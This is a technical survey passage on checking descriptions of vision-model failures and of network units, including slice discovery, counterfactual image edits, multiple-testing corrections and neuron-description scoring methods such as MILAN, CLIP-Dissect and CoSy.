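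A second classifier can help separate the two kinds of failure. Metzen and colleagues found that VGG16 called 25% of the orange minivans snowplows, while a newer network, ConvNeXt-B, did so for only 1%. Since ConvNeXt-B recognised the minivans, they conclude that the images showed minivans. They then found 16 real photographs that fitted the description. VGG16 called 8 of them snowplows and ConvNeXt-B called 6. The failure therefore also occurs on real photographs, but testing on generated images had almost entirely missed it for ConvNeXt-B. Sixteen photographs are too few to estimate ConvNeXt-B's failure rate precisely, but enough to rule out a rate near 1%.

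Generators can also change one attribute along with another. If a generator always draws dim scenes with smaller birds, a classifier that fails on small birds will appear to fail in dim light. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) studies this problem with a method from statistics. It varies the attributes of simple computer-drawn scenes independently and scores each attribute by how much the model's loss varies between the attribute's values, relative to how much it varies within them. In one test, Sarkar made a generator change an object's size whenever it changed the drawing style. The score for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the score for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. But detecting this required comparison with a second generator that varied style and size independently, which a tester rarely has.

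The same scores can miss the most important fault. Sarkar trained a shape classifier on data in which horizontal position predicted the shape. Position scored 2.1, while the shape's size, which he hadn't tampered with, scored 5.8. He has not yet tried the method on modern image generators, which separate attributes less cleanly than his drawing programs do.

The most direct check is to compare results on generated images with results on real ones. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one make of scanner, then used a generator to make the test images look as if they came from another make. Across 18 pairs of predicted and real changes in performance, the correlation was 0.93. The best of the usual tests, which change an image's sharpness, contrast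 or brightness, reached 0.30.

The correlation of 0.93 probably overstates how well the method compares individual classifiers. Half of the pairs come from a scanner switch that worsened performance and half from the reverse switch, which improved it, so getting the direction right is enough for a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which is based on ranks, was only 0.49. For mammograms, the ordinary correlation was 0.69. The generated images gave the right direction in 96% of cases but underestimated the size of the change, especially for one of the three scanners. A tester could reasonably use such images to identify scanners likely to worsen performance, but not to predict an error rate.

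The generator in these experiments had also trained on images from the scanners in question. Those images did not need diagnoses, which saves time when a radiologist has to do the labelling. But if a hospital had no images from a scanner, the generator would have no examples of that scanner's output to train on.

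## Checking whether a description of failures is true

Every method so far produces a sentence such as "fails on waterbirds photographed on land", and someone then has to decide whether to believe it. This involves three checks, each needing different evidence. A person can judge whether the sentence fits the images in the group by looking at them. Checking whether the classifier also fails on new images that fit the sentence requires more labelled images. Testing whether the named attribute causes the failure requires changing that attribute while keeping the rest of the image the same.

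A description can fit a group of failures and predict new ones without identifying their cause. Suppose a bird classifier makes mistakes in dim light, and most forest photographs are dim. "Waterbirds in forests" fits the group, and the classifier will also fail on new photographs of waterbirds in forests. But the dim light causes the mistakes, not the trees, so retraining on sunlit forest photographs would fix little.

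### A study with 15 people

Earlier evaluations often stopped once someone found a phrase that fitted most of a group's images. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether such phrases were true. They trained a network, without planting any faults in it, to detect objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, the method that clusters a network's activations in two dimensions. As a baseline, they added four random sets of images in which the network had missed the object.

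The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source a slice came from. Three people saw each slice. For every slice, they looked at the top 20 images with the errors marked, wrote one description of the group and selected the images that matched it.

To test a description, Johnson and colleagues ranked images of the same object by their CLIP similarity to the description, then checked the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the 100 images closest to a plain prompt such as "a photo of broccoli". They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower on the matching images. They left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each.

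The table gives the results, along with two repeat analyses that used other ways of choosing images.

| Source of the slice | Images that fitted, out of 20 | Correct descriptions | Correct, compared with all images of the object | Correct, with a different search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |

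In the main analysis, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino clearly helped, but about a quarter of the descriptions people wrote for its slices were wrong, and people who saw only random errors still wrote correct descriptions about a third of the time.

Descriptions that matched more of the images in their slice were hardly more likely to be correct (the correlation was 0.06). Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

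This makes sense because a description fits well when many of the errors match it, but it is true only if many of the images that match it are errors. If 60% of all broccoli photographs show a plate, about 60% of a random set of errors will show one too, even if plates don't affect the error rate. The same problem arises with a phrase that fits the images to which a single unit in a network responds most. Slice discovery methods make the problem worse because they search for errors, as in the earlier example of zebras with people.

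The participants also disagreed about what they saw. All three people wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one they all described as "broccoli on pizza". For 30%, they wrote three different descriptions. The counting method favors agreement, because it treats two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. In a pilot study that didn't limit people to one concept per slice, they often joined two concepts, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal".

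The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers searched for test images, because CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical views. The network detected the broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to the plain prompt, but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Depending on the analysis, between 37% and 68% of all descriptions were correct. The three sources ranked in the same order in every analysis, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage. The test images also came from the same pool that the algorithms searched, so some may have belonged to the slice, which would make a description look better than it is.

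Coherence remains a popular way to rank slices. Konforti and colleagues rank theirs by how closely the images cluster and how often the wrong predictions agree, with a penalty for very small slices. This is a reasonable way to decide which slices to look at first, but judging by the user study, it does little to predict which descriptions will prove true.

### Slices that look bad by luck

Some slices look bad only because of chance. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images, and a program checks slices of 20 images each that have nothing to do with its errors. The chance of five or more errors in one slice is

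P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(20, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.043

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 20. Among 1,000 such slices, about 43 would have an accuracy of 75% or less, and each would have a readable name. Testing these 43 on 20 new images each would leave about two. This is one reason why the gap for HiBug's lipstick slices roughly halved on new photographs.

Twenty new images are too few to confirm a real fault reliably. If the model's true accuracy on a slice is 75%, it will make fewer than five errors 41% of the time, and the tester will wrongly dismiss the fault. With 100 new images and a cut-off of 18 errors, an ordinary slice reaches the cut-off 1% of the time and the faulty one 96% of the time.

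Another option is to demand stronger evidence from the original images. One of the two standards described in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) is based on the familywise error rate, the probability of accepting at least one false finding. This rate grows quickly with the number of tests. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) puts it above 64% for twenty independent tests at the usual 5% level, and above 99% for a hundred. The Bonferroni correction controls the rate by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests.

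The false discovery rate is a less strict criterion. It is the expected share of accepted findings that are false, E[V / max(R, 1)], where R is the number of findings accepted and V is the number of those that are false. To control it at a level q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m, and accepts the findings with the k smallest p-values.

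Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 slices are truly faulty, with an accuracy of 75%, and the other 950 are ordinary. On average, the different rules would keep roughly these numbers:

| Rule | Ordinary slices kept | Faulty slices kept |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 errors in 20 | 41 | 29 |
| Bonferroni at 5% (at least 10 errors in 20) | 0 | 1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% (about 9 errors in 20) | 0 | 2 |
| At least 5 errors in 20, then at least 18 in 100 new images | 0.4 | 28 |

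Both corrections remove the false findings, but also nearly all the real ones, because 20 images contain too little information. Testing on new images keeps almost every real fault that passed the first round, but requires about 7,000 more labelled images, 100 for each of the 70 slices.

A correction also can't fix a test that uses the same images a method like Domino used to build its groups. The calculation above assumes that nobody looked at the errors when forming the slice. That is true of a slice defined by tags, but Domino forms its groups using the predictions and labels. A high error rate in one of its groups is therefore unsurprising, and testing it requires other images.

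*FreaAI* (2021), which describes a tool for slicing tabular data, points out that of two slices with the same accuracy, the larger is stronger evidence of a real failure, because small slices are more likely to be artefacts. PlaneSpot also favours larger groups, since it ranks groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. *FreaAI* also raises the problem of overlap between slices. Slices such as "forest", "forest, dim" and "forest, dim, gull" share images, so one unlucky batch can make all of them look bad.

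When a program generates slices one after another, nobody knows the total number of tests in advance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) handles this with alpha-investing, which starts with a budget for false findings, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery.

*GH-ESD* checks whether errors rise as a hypothesis fits better, rather than whether the error rate is high. It rejected "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent, and could not reach a conclusion about cars hidden behind trees because there were too few examples. The trend test improved the F1 score by an average of 3.7% over a simple error-rate threshold. A version based on rank correlation held up after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

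### Tests with every fault known

Johnson and colleagues could check the descriptions people wrote, but they couldn't count the failures everyone missed, because nobody knows all the faults of a network trained on ordinary photographs. SpotCheck, a test by Plumb and colleagues that uses generated pictures of squares, makes it possible to do both.

In each of 100 settings, six to eight features of the pictures vary, such as the colour, size and texture of the shapes. A fault is a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a striped orange square and orange text on a speckled background. Training on mislabelled pictures produced the intended faults. The networks were right on 99% of the pictures outside the faults and on almost none inside them, which rules out other coherent failures.

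A group belongs to a fault if at least 80% of its pictures show that fault. A method discovers a fault if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the fault's pictures. This rule lets a user combine "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" into "zebras". The recovery rates of 88% for PlaneSpot and 64% for Domino come from this rule. Only 2% of PlaneSpot's groups and 7% of Domino's belonged to no fault.

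These false discovery rates are far lower than the share of wrong descriptions in the user study. The faults in SpotCheck are extreme, with accuracy dropping from 99% to almost zero, so they are easy to distinguish from chance. SpotCheck also scores the groups directly, so nobody has to describe them. Its results are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often a description of a real network's failures will be true.

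SpotCheck also shows what makes a fault hard to find, apart from the presence of other faults in the same network. Faults that depend on more features cover fewer pictures, and every method except Spotlight found them less often. All the methods had trouble with faults that depended on whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture. Methods that used an outside network's features were more sensitive to the kind of feature that defined the fault than methods that used the classifier's own activations. Two settings of one method did equally well on average but differed on narrow and broad faults, so there may be no single setting that finds every fault. A user with a real network also has no known faults to help choose a setting.

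Plumb and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on COCO photographs, where a narrow fault might be "elephants with people" and a broad one "zebras". Narrow faults were again harder to find. The researchers mislabelled photographs to plant the faults, but the networks learned all of the intended faults in only 65 of 90 settings. The networks may also have had faults that nobody planted, so the researchers couldn't compute a false discovery rate for photographs.

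### Scoring a list of sentences

SpotCheck scores groups of images. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, proposed ways to score the sentences, for methods that choose from a fixed list. In one example, a model that labels every pixel of a street scene had trained on clear daytime images, and the researchers tested it on fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their list had 148 sentences, such as "An image taken at night". A sentence s describes a true failure if

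ω(s) < ω(all) − β

where ω(s) is the model's average performance on the images that fit s, ω(all) is its average on all images, and β is a margin. The methods sort the difficult images into clusters and return three sentences for each. Csurka and colleagues then compute four scores.

| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average hardness ratio | Share of a cluster's sentences that describe true failures, averaged over clusters | Whether the sentences fit the cluster, and failures that no sentence mentions |
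| Average coverage ratio | Share of a cluster's images that its sentences fit, averaged over sentences and clusters | Whether the model does badly on other images that fit |
| True positive rate | Share of the true failure sentences that the method returns | False sentences returned along with them |
| Jaccard index | True failure sentences returned, divided by all sentences that are true failures, returned or both | Whether a low score comes from omissions or from false sentences |

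If ten of the 148 sentences on the list describe true failures and a method returns twelve sentences, six of them true, its true positive rate is 6/10 = 0.6 and its Jaccard index is 6/16 = 0.375. A method that returned all 148 sentences would have a true positive rate of 1 but a Jaccard index of 0.07.

The scores often disagreed. The simplest method, which returns the sentences closest to each cluster, had the best coverage, but on street scenes from India few of its sentences described true failures. On the bad-weather images, most methods returned sentences about fog and rain. These fitted the clusters, but the model's performance in fog and rain wasn't far enough below average to count as a failure. Csurka and colleagues consider these mistakes less serious because they only just missed the margin, but none of the four scores takes this into account. Methods that contrast a difficult cluster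 with the nearest easy one missed "taken at night", a true failure, because the easy cluster also contained night scenes.

All four scores depend on which sentences are on the list. A failure missing from the list can't count against a method, while a list with many synonyms can penalize a method that returns only a few sentences. For example, a longer list from a language model included "enigmatic night" and "miraculous midnight", and such a method gets a low true positive rate for leaving phrases like these out.

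The researchers often used two question-answering models to decide which images fit a sentence, and counted an image as a match only if both models answered yes. This method was right 83% of the time when compared with human labels on one dataset, but it missed 62% of the true matches. The failures treated as "true" are therefore no more reliable than the models' labels. A high score also wouldn't show that darkness causes the errors, since night scenes may differ from day scenes in other ways.

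### Changing only the named attribute

Prabhu and colleagues criticised several earlier methods for offering reasons for failures without testing them. The direct test is to take images, change only the attribute in the description and measure how the prediction changes:

effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ′)]

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, xᵢ is an image and xᵢ′ is the same image after the change.

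For the bird classifier, a tester can paste the same 100 gulls onto a photo of a lake and then onto a photo of a forest. Suppose the classifier labels 90 gulls correctly on the lake and 55 in the forest, with 38 labels changing from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. If the background made no difference, changes in the two directions should be about equally common, and a split of 38 to 3 would be extremely unlikely. The tester should also paste the gulls onto a photo of a second lake. If that causes nearly as many mistakes, the cause is the pasting or the particular photo rather than the forest.

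It also helps to run the test in reverse, starting from images the classifier gets wrong. In the dim forest example, brightening the photographs would remove the mistakes, but replacing the trees would not.

Real photographs are harder to edit cleanly. Prabhu and colleagues check each edit by comparing how CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption change, and keep the edit only if both change in similar directions. This can catch an edit that fails to make the intended change, but may miss one that also changes something else. According to *Causal-Adapter* (2025), such side effects are common in image generators that have learned spurious correlations. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows an example in which an older method, ACE, put dark patches on some women's chins when making young faces look old, because beards and age were correlated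 among the men in the data. If a classifier's output changed on those faces, the patches might be the reason rather than age.

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) try to limit side effects by editing an image's CLIP vector instead of its caption. They move the vector along one of 6,144 directions from a public dictionary of CLIP's space, then use a generator to turn the result into an image. They count an edit only if it flips the real classifier's decision and measurably changes the intended feature.

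This method was applied to a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars on railways. The dominant direction in the images was named "trains", which did not explain the classifier's decision. Other directions did flip the decision, including "tracks", which had 40 verified flips.

The edited pairs also showed that some of the directions' automatic names were misleading. "Tracks" meant a central view down a receding track, not rails anywhere in the image, and "bin" changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason for the classifier's decision. A direction can have a real causal effect but the wrong name, so someone still has to look at the images. The directions also aren't fully independent, so moving along one may change several visible things.

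Overwriting a concept bottleneck model's prediction of "lake" requires no image editing, but it only shows how the predicted label depends on that prediction, not how the model responds to an actual lake.

### A procedure for accepting or rejecting a description

1. Have two people sort the same few dozen images into those that fit the description and those that don't. If they disagree often, reword it.
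2. Before collecting new images, decide how large a difference in error rates would matter, and count all the descriptions under test, including the unpromising ones.
3. Collect about 100 new images that fit the description and a comparison set of the same class that doesn't. Search for both in the same way, and have a person remove the misfits without seeing the classifier's predictions.
4. Compare the error rates and correct for the number of descriptions. Reject the description if the new images rule out a difference large enough to matter. If there are too few images to tell, leave it undecided.
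5. If the difference holds up, accept the words "fails on", and report both error rates and the number of images.
6. Before writing "because of", change only the named attribute, and make a control edit that leaves it alone. If the predictions barely move, or move as much for the control, keep "fails on" and look for another cause.

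## Describing what units inside a vision network respond to

New images can confirm that a bird classifier fails on waterbirds photographed on land, and edited images can confirm that the background causes the failure, but neither shows which part of the network is responsible. An engineer could locate the fault by finding units (single neurons, channels or learned features inside the network) that respond to water and showing that the classifier depends on them.

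Inspecting a network's units can also reveal problems that cause no errors on a test set. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) audited classifiers trained on photographs with faces blurred to protect privacy. Automatic descriptions helped the researchers find 142 units in these classifiers that still responded to faces, compared with 213 in classifiers trained on the unblurred photographs. Some of the 142 seemed to respond mostly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

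Most of these descriptions cover only what activates a unit, not how the network uses the activation. A unit described as "responds to water" could have no influence on the predicted label. The description can suggest a unit to investigate, but someone still has to change or remove the unit to test its effect.

### From fixed labels to free text

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched units to a fixed list of labels. They merged several datasets into one, called Broden, with labels for more than 1,000 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so the dataset records which part of a picture is sky and which is grass.

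A channel in an image network applies the same filter at every position, so its output for one image is a small map of activations. For each channel, Bau and colleagues find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the region M above that level. They then compare M with the region L that has a given label:

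IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over the images, and IoU stands for intersection over union. The unit gets the label with the highest IoU, provided that IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area, but M is always small, which limits the IoU a unit can reach. If sky covers 5% of all pixels, a unit that is active only on sky can't score above about 0.1.

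People who saw the 15 image regions that activated each unit most strongly accepted 71% of the labels in the last of five layers but 37% in the first. They accepted more of the labels that other people had written for the same units, 91% in the last layer and 82% in the first. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden gets a poor label or none.

MILAN, the method behind the audit of blurred faces, writes free text instead. It represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. For this set of regions E, it looks for the description d with the highest pointwise mutual information:

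pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for an arbitrary unit. Subtracting the second term penalises descriptions that would suit almost anything. It also penalises words like "the", which in practice made the text ungrammatical. MILAN therefore multiplies the second term by 0.2 and chooses among 50 descriptions that already have a high p(d | E).

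Suppose a unit responds to grass near animals. The description "animals" might have a probability of 0.10 for the image regions that activate the unit and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" might have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001. MILAN would choose "animals" if it used only the first probability. The weighted formula gives "animals" a score of −1.70 and "grass near animals" a score of −1.61, so MILAN chooses the more specific description.

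To estimate both probabilities, the researchers collected three human-written descriptions for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, then trained a captioning model and a language model on them. MILAN's descriptions matched people's better than Network Dissection's labels did, but it made odd mistakes on unfamiliar material. It described a unit that responded to animals, food and musical instruments as "noodle dishes", and one that responded to sea life as "similar color patterns".

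CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng (2022) introduced in a paper of the same name, needs neither pixel labels nor human descriptions of units. Its inputs are the network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of phrases, such as the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores every phrase against every image, which gives each phrase a pattern of scores across the images. The program then records the unit's average activation on each image and looks for the phrase whose pattern matches best:

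score(t) = Σₓ log(1 + wₓ (p(t | x) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

Here p(t | x) is the probability CLIP gives to phrase t for image x, and p(t) measures how well the phrase fits the other units in the layer. The weight wₓ falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. An image with zero weight contributes log 1 = 0, so only the top 100 images affect the result.

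Oikarinen and Weng tested the formula on the last layer of a classifier, where each unit stands for a class and the correct name is known. With the 1,000 class names as candidates, the formula named 95.0% of the units correctly, compared with 15.9% for plain cosine similarity between the two patterns. For 500 random units from inside networks, where the correct descriptions aren't known, they judged 65.5% of the descriptions a good match.

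CLIP-Dissect can correctly name a unit even when the thing it stands for is absent from the images used to test it. With a dataset that contained no birds, it correctly named 22 of the 59 units that stood for bird species, apparently from pictures of things like dolphins and dinosaurs that activated them slightly. But it works only where CLIP works, and it does not account for where in the image a unit is active.

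| Method | What it needs besides the network | Possible descriptions | Time for five layers of a ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Images with pixel-level labels | Labels in the dataset | Over 4 hours |
| MILAN | Images, and models trained on people's descriptions of units | Free text | 56 minutes |
| CLIP-Dissect | Images, a list of phrases, and CLIP | Phrases on the list | 4 minutes |

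### Units with more than one role

The MILAN paper describes a unit that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that involves several units.

For example, two units could represent three features. "Dog" activates only the first unit, "snow" activates only the second, and "cupcake" activates both equally. If images rarely contain more than one of the three, later layers can distinguish them by the relative strength of the two activations. But a person who studies only the first unit will find that it responds to both dogs and cupcakes.

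A unit can also respond to different things at different activation levels. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe a ResNet-50 unit that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. They therefore explain units with weighted sums of concepts. The sum for snow and skiing begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

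Another response to polysemantic units is to look for the underlying directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that takes a layer's activations e and re-expresses them as a longer list of features z, from which it tries to rebuild the original:

z = σ(W(e − b) + c)  and  ê = Dz + b

W, D, b and c are learned numbers, and σ is a function that typically sets negative values to zero. Training brings ê close to e while keeping most entries of z at or near zero. Each column of D is a direction in the layer, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person would recognise.

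In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested this hope on 27 combinations of autoencoder design, vision network and image collection. They adapted a method that OpenAI researchers had introduced for language models in 2023, in which a language model has to predict a feature's activations from a description:

1. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4 × 4 grid laid over every image.
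2. A language model reads the captions for five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the feature's activation in each cell, and writes a description of the feature.
3. A language model reads this description and the captions for ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones, and predicts the activation in each cell.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

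The average score for a combination ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, out of a perfect 1. The autoencoders rebuilt the networks' activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variation, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that people can understand the features. Sparsity didn't guarantee understandable features either. The design with about half its features active at a time scored 0.15 to 0.35, the one with a fifth active scored 0.02 to 0.16, and the one with under 1% active scored 0.28 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability mostly didn't agree with one another as expected, and none was strongly correlated with the prediction score.

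Some individual features were much clearer. In a survey of 16 people, most recognised one feature as "branches" and another as "water", and the language model's scores for these were 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 images, the model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but with so few images the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

The low averages may partly reflect the method, because the captioning model describes only textures, shapes and colours. A feature that depends on something else will look unpredictable even if a person would easily recognise it. The scores also don't show whether the autoencoders' features are clearer than the networks' original units.

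### Why the strongest activations flatter a description

The easiest way to check a unit's description is to show people the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) explain in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* why this isn't enough. They imagine a unit that responds to pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The two dogs and the cat activate the unit.

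| Description | Share of activating images that fit it | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checking only the activating images gives "animal" a perfect score, because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are not among them. Checking only images that fit the description gives "dog" a perfect score, even though the unit also responds to cats. IoU accounts for both kinds of mistake.

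The strongest activations also account for only a tiny part of a unit's effect on the network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero and measured the change in accuracy and loss on 50,000 images. The 15 images that activated a unit most (the number MILAN uses) accounted for 0.26% of its total effect on average, about nine times their share of the images. The top 100 images accounted for 1.5%, and the top half for 77%.

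It is therefore better to measure how well a description predicts the unit's activation on all images. Oikarinen and Weng have SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimate the probability cᵢ that the described concept is present in image i, and compare this with the unit's activation aᵢ:

ρ = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c)

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, where ā and c̄ are averages and σₐ and σ_c are standard deviations. Each bear that leaves the unit inactive lowers the score for "animal". *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a similar score to compare predicted and actual activations region by region within images.

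Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ran two checks on 18 scores to see which are trustworthy. They took a correct description and either randomly removed half of its labels, as if it were too narrow, or added wrong labels, as if it were too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

### Generating images from the description

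If nobody has photographs that fit a description, an image generator can make some. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) use the description as a prompt for Stable Diffusion XL, generate 50 or so images, and compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. With A₁ for the activations on generated images and A₀ for those on photographs, the two scores are

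AUC = share of pairs (a from A₀, b from A₁) in which a < b

MAD = (mean of A₁ − mean of A₀) / standard deviation of A₀

An AUC of 0.5 means the unit responds no more to the generated images than to random photographs, and an AUC of 1 means it always responds more. Kopf and colleagues first tested CoSy on output units, whose correct names are known. The correct names averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. The units responded only slightly more to generated images than to real ones of the same class.

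For units in the second-to-last layer of six networks, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions had an average AUC between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the network. INVERT, which picks the dataset label that best separates activating images from others, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, but it had an advantage because it chooses labels by AUC. MILAN averaged only 0.44 to 0.65, close to random.

The image generator may account for some of MILAN's low score, since descriptions like "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing" are hard to draw. But MILAN also came last among eight methods in a later comparison based on predicting activations on real photographs, so generated images can't be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that MILAN was trained to write what people say about the 15 images that activate a unit most strongly, and matching people's descriptions of those images is a poor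 guide to how well a description fits the unit's response to other images.

Both of CoSy's scores fail the checks that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng devised, because they are not good at exposing descriptions that cover only part of a unit's behaviour. Generated images of dogs, for instance, would activate the pets unit far more than most photographs do, so "dog" would score almost as well as "pet". CoSy is good at exposing descriptions that have nothing to do with a unit, and it is still used, for example in *LINE* (2026), which presents a newer method for describing units.

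### Affordable crowd ratings

Predictions and generated images both rely on another model's understanding of the description. People could instead label which images fit the description, and their labels could replace SigLIP's estimates in the correlation, but this is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that labelling all 50,000 images for one description, with three raters per image, would cost about $600.

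A random sample would be cheaper but often useless. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a heron, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none, and then the correlation can't be calculated. The researchers solve this with importance sampling, which means choosing informative images more often and correcting for it afterwards. They draw each image with a probability

q(x) ∝ | a(x) · s(x) + 0.001 |

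where a(x) is the unit's activation and s(x) is SigLIP's guess at whether the concept is present, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The small constant is meant to give every image some chance of selection. Each sampled image then gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in a plain random sample. An image that is 20 times as likely to be drawn counts for a twentieth as much, so oversampling herons doesn't inflate the score. This method was about as accurate as plain random sampling with a thirtieth of the labels.

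Raters also make mistakes. Their error rate was about 13%, which is a serious problem for rare concepts because false alarms can outnumber true sightings. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability. If the prior is 1% and both raters think the image shows a heron, the probability that it does is

0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.31

A majority vote would have counted this as definitely a heron. Using SigLIP's guess for each image as the prior cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. Together, the two techniques reduced the estimated cost of a study of 1,000 descriptions from $108,000 to $720, with two raters and 90 images for each description.

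The study compared five methods on 100 units from each of two networks. The average correlations were 0.19 for single-concept linear explanations, 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect, and 0.12 each for INVERT, DnD (a method based on language models), and MAIA (an AI agent that runs its own experiments). Even the highest correlation, 0.19, means that the description accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation, although errors in the ratings probably lower the figure.

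The ranking may favor the linear explanations because they came from SigLIP, which also influenced the choice of images and the prior. With the prior fixed at 1% for every image, the linear explanations still came first in both networks, but their average lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank from about 0.04 to 0.03. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the linear explanations do best because only they were designed to cover the whole range of activations.

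### Scores that don't depend on the description

A description's score should depend on what the description says, but *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that simple rules can get high scores on several public benchmarks without using the description. The benchmarks concern features of language models, which respond to words rather than image regions, but vision researchers have borrowed some of the same scoring methods.

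In one common test, a language model reads a feature's description and some short texts with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. The marks are on words that activate the feature in real examples, and on other words in decoys. The program that builds the test marks only the more strongly activating words in real examples but bases the number of marks in decoys on all the activating words, so decoys have 3.6 marks on average and real examples have 1.9.

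Chen's rule counts the marks and answers "yes" unless the count matches the decoys'. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real examples and on decoys, was 0.969 over 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. The rule required the decoys' mark count as input, but a version that calculated that count from the test reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

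In one collection of short texts used to test descriptions, the word that activated the feature most was in the middle of the text in 91% of cases. Predicting a high activation for the middle word and zero elsewhere therefore gave an average correlation of 0.73 without any description. Another test mixed texts that strongly activated a feature with random ones. A predictor given only each text's average activation reached 0.29, while GPT-4 with a description reached 0.16. Chiaburu and colleagues' score for vision features uses a similar mix of strong and random images, so a vague description that only separates the two groups could get part of the score without identifying the right region.

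These results don't show that language models exploit the clues. When Chen rebuilt the first test with the same distribution of marks in real examples and decoys, the counting rule fell to chance (0.499), but the accuracy of the one original scorer he could rerun barely changed. He also found no evidence that the clues had changed which features ranked highest. This is only weak evidence that the rankings were unaffected, because his test for changed rankings failed to detect a clue he had planted in all 200 trials.

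The practical remedy is to report the score with the description alongside the best score a rule can get without it. Chen also recommends cutting texts at random positions, marking decoys the same way as real examples, and reporting separately how well a description predicts differences within a text. Swapping descriptions between features is a useful control. On texts cut at random positions, one scoring model had an average correlation of 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with swapped ones, so it must have been using them. The same control would work for images and takes almost no extra effort.

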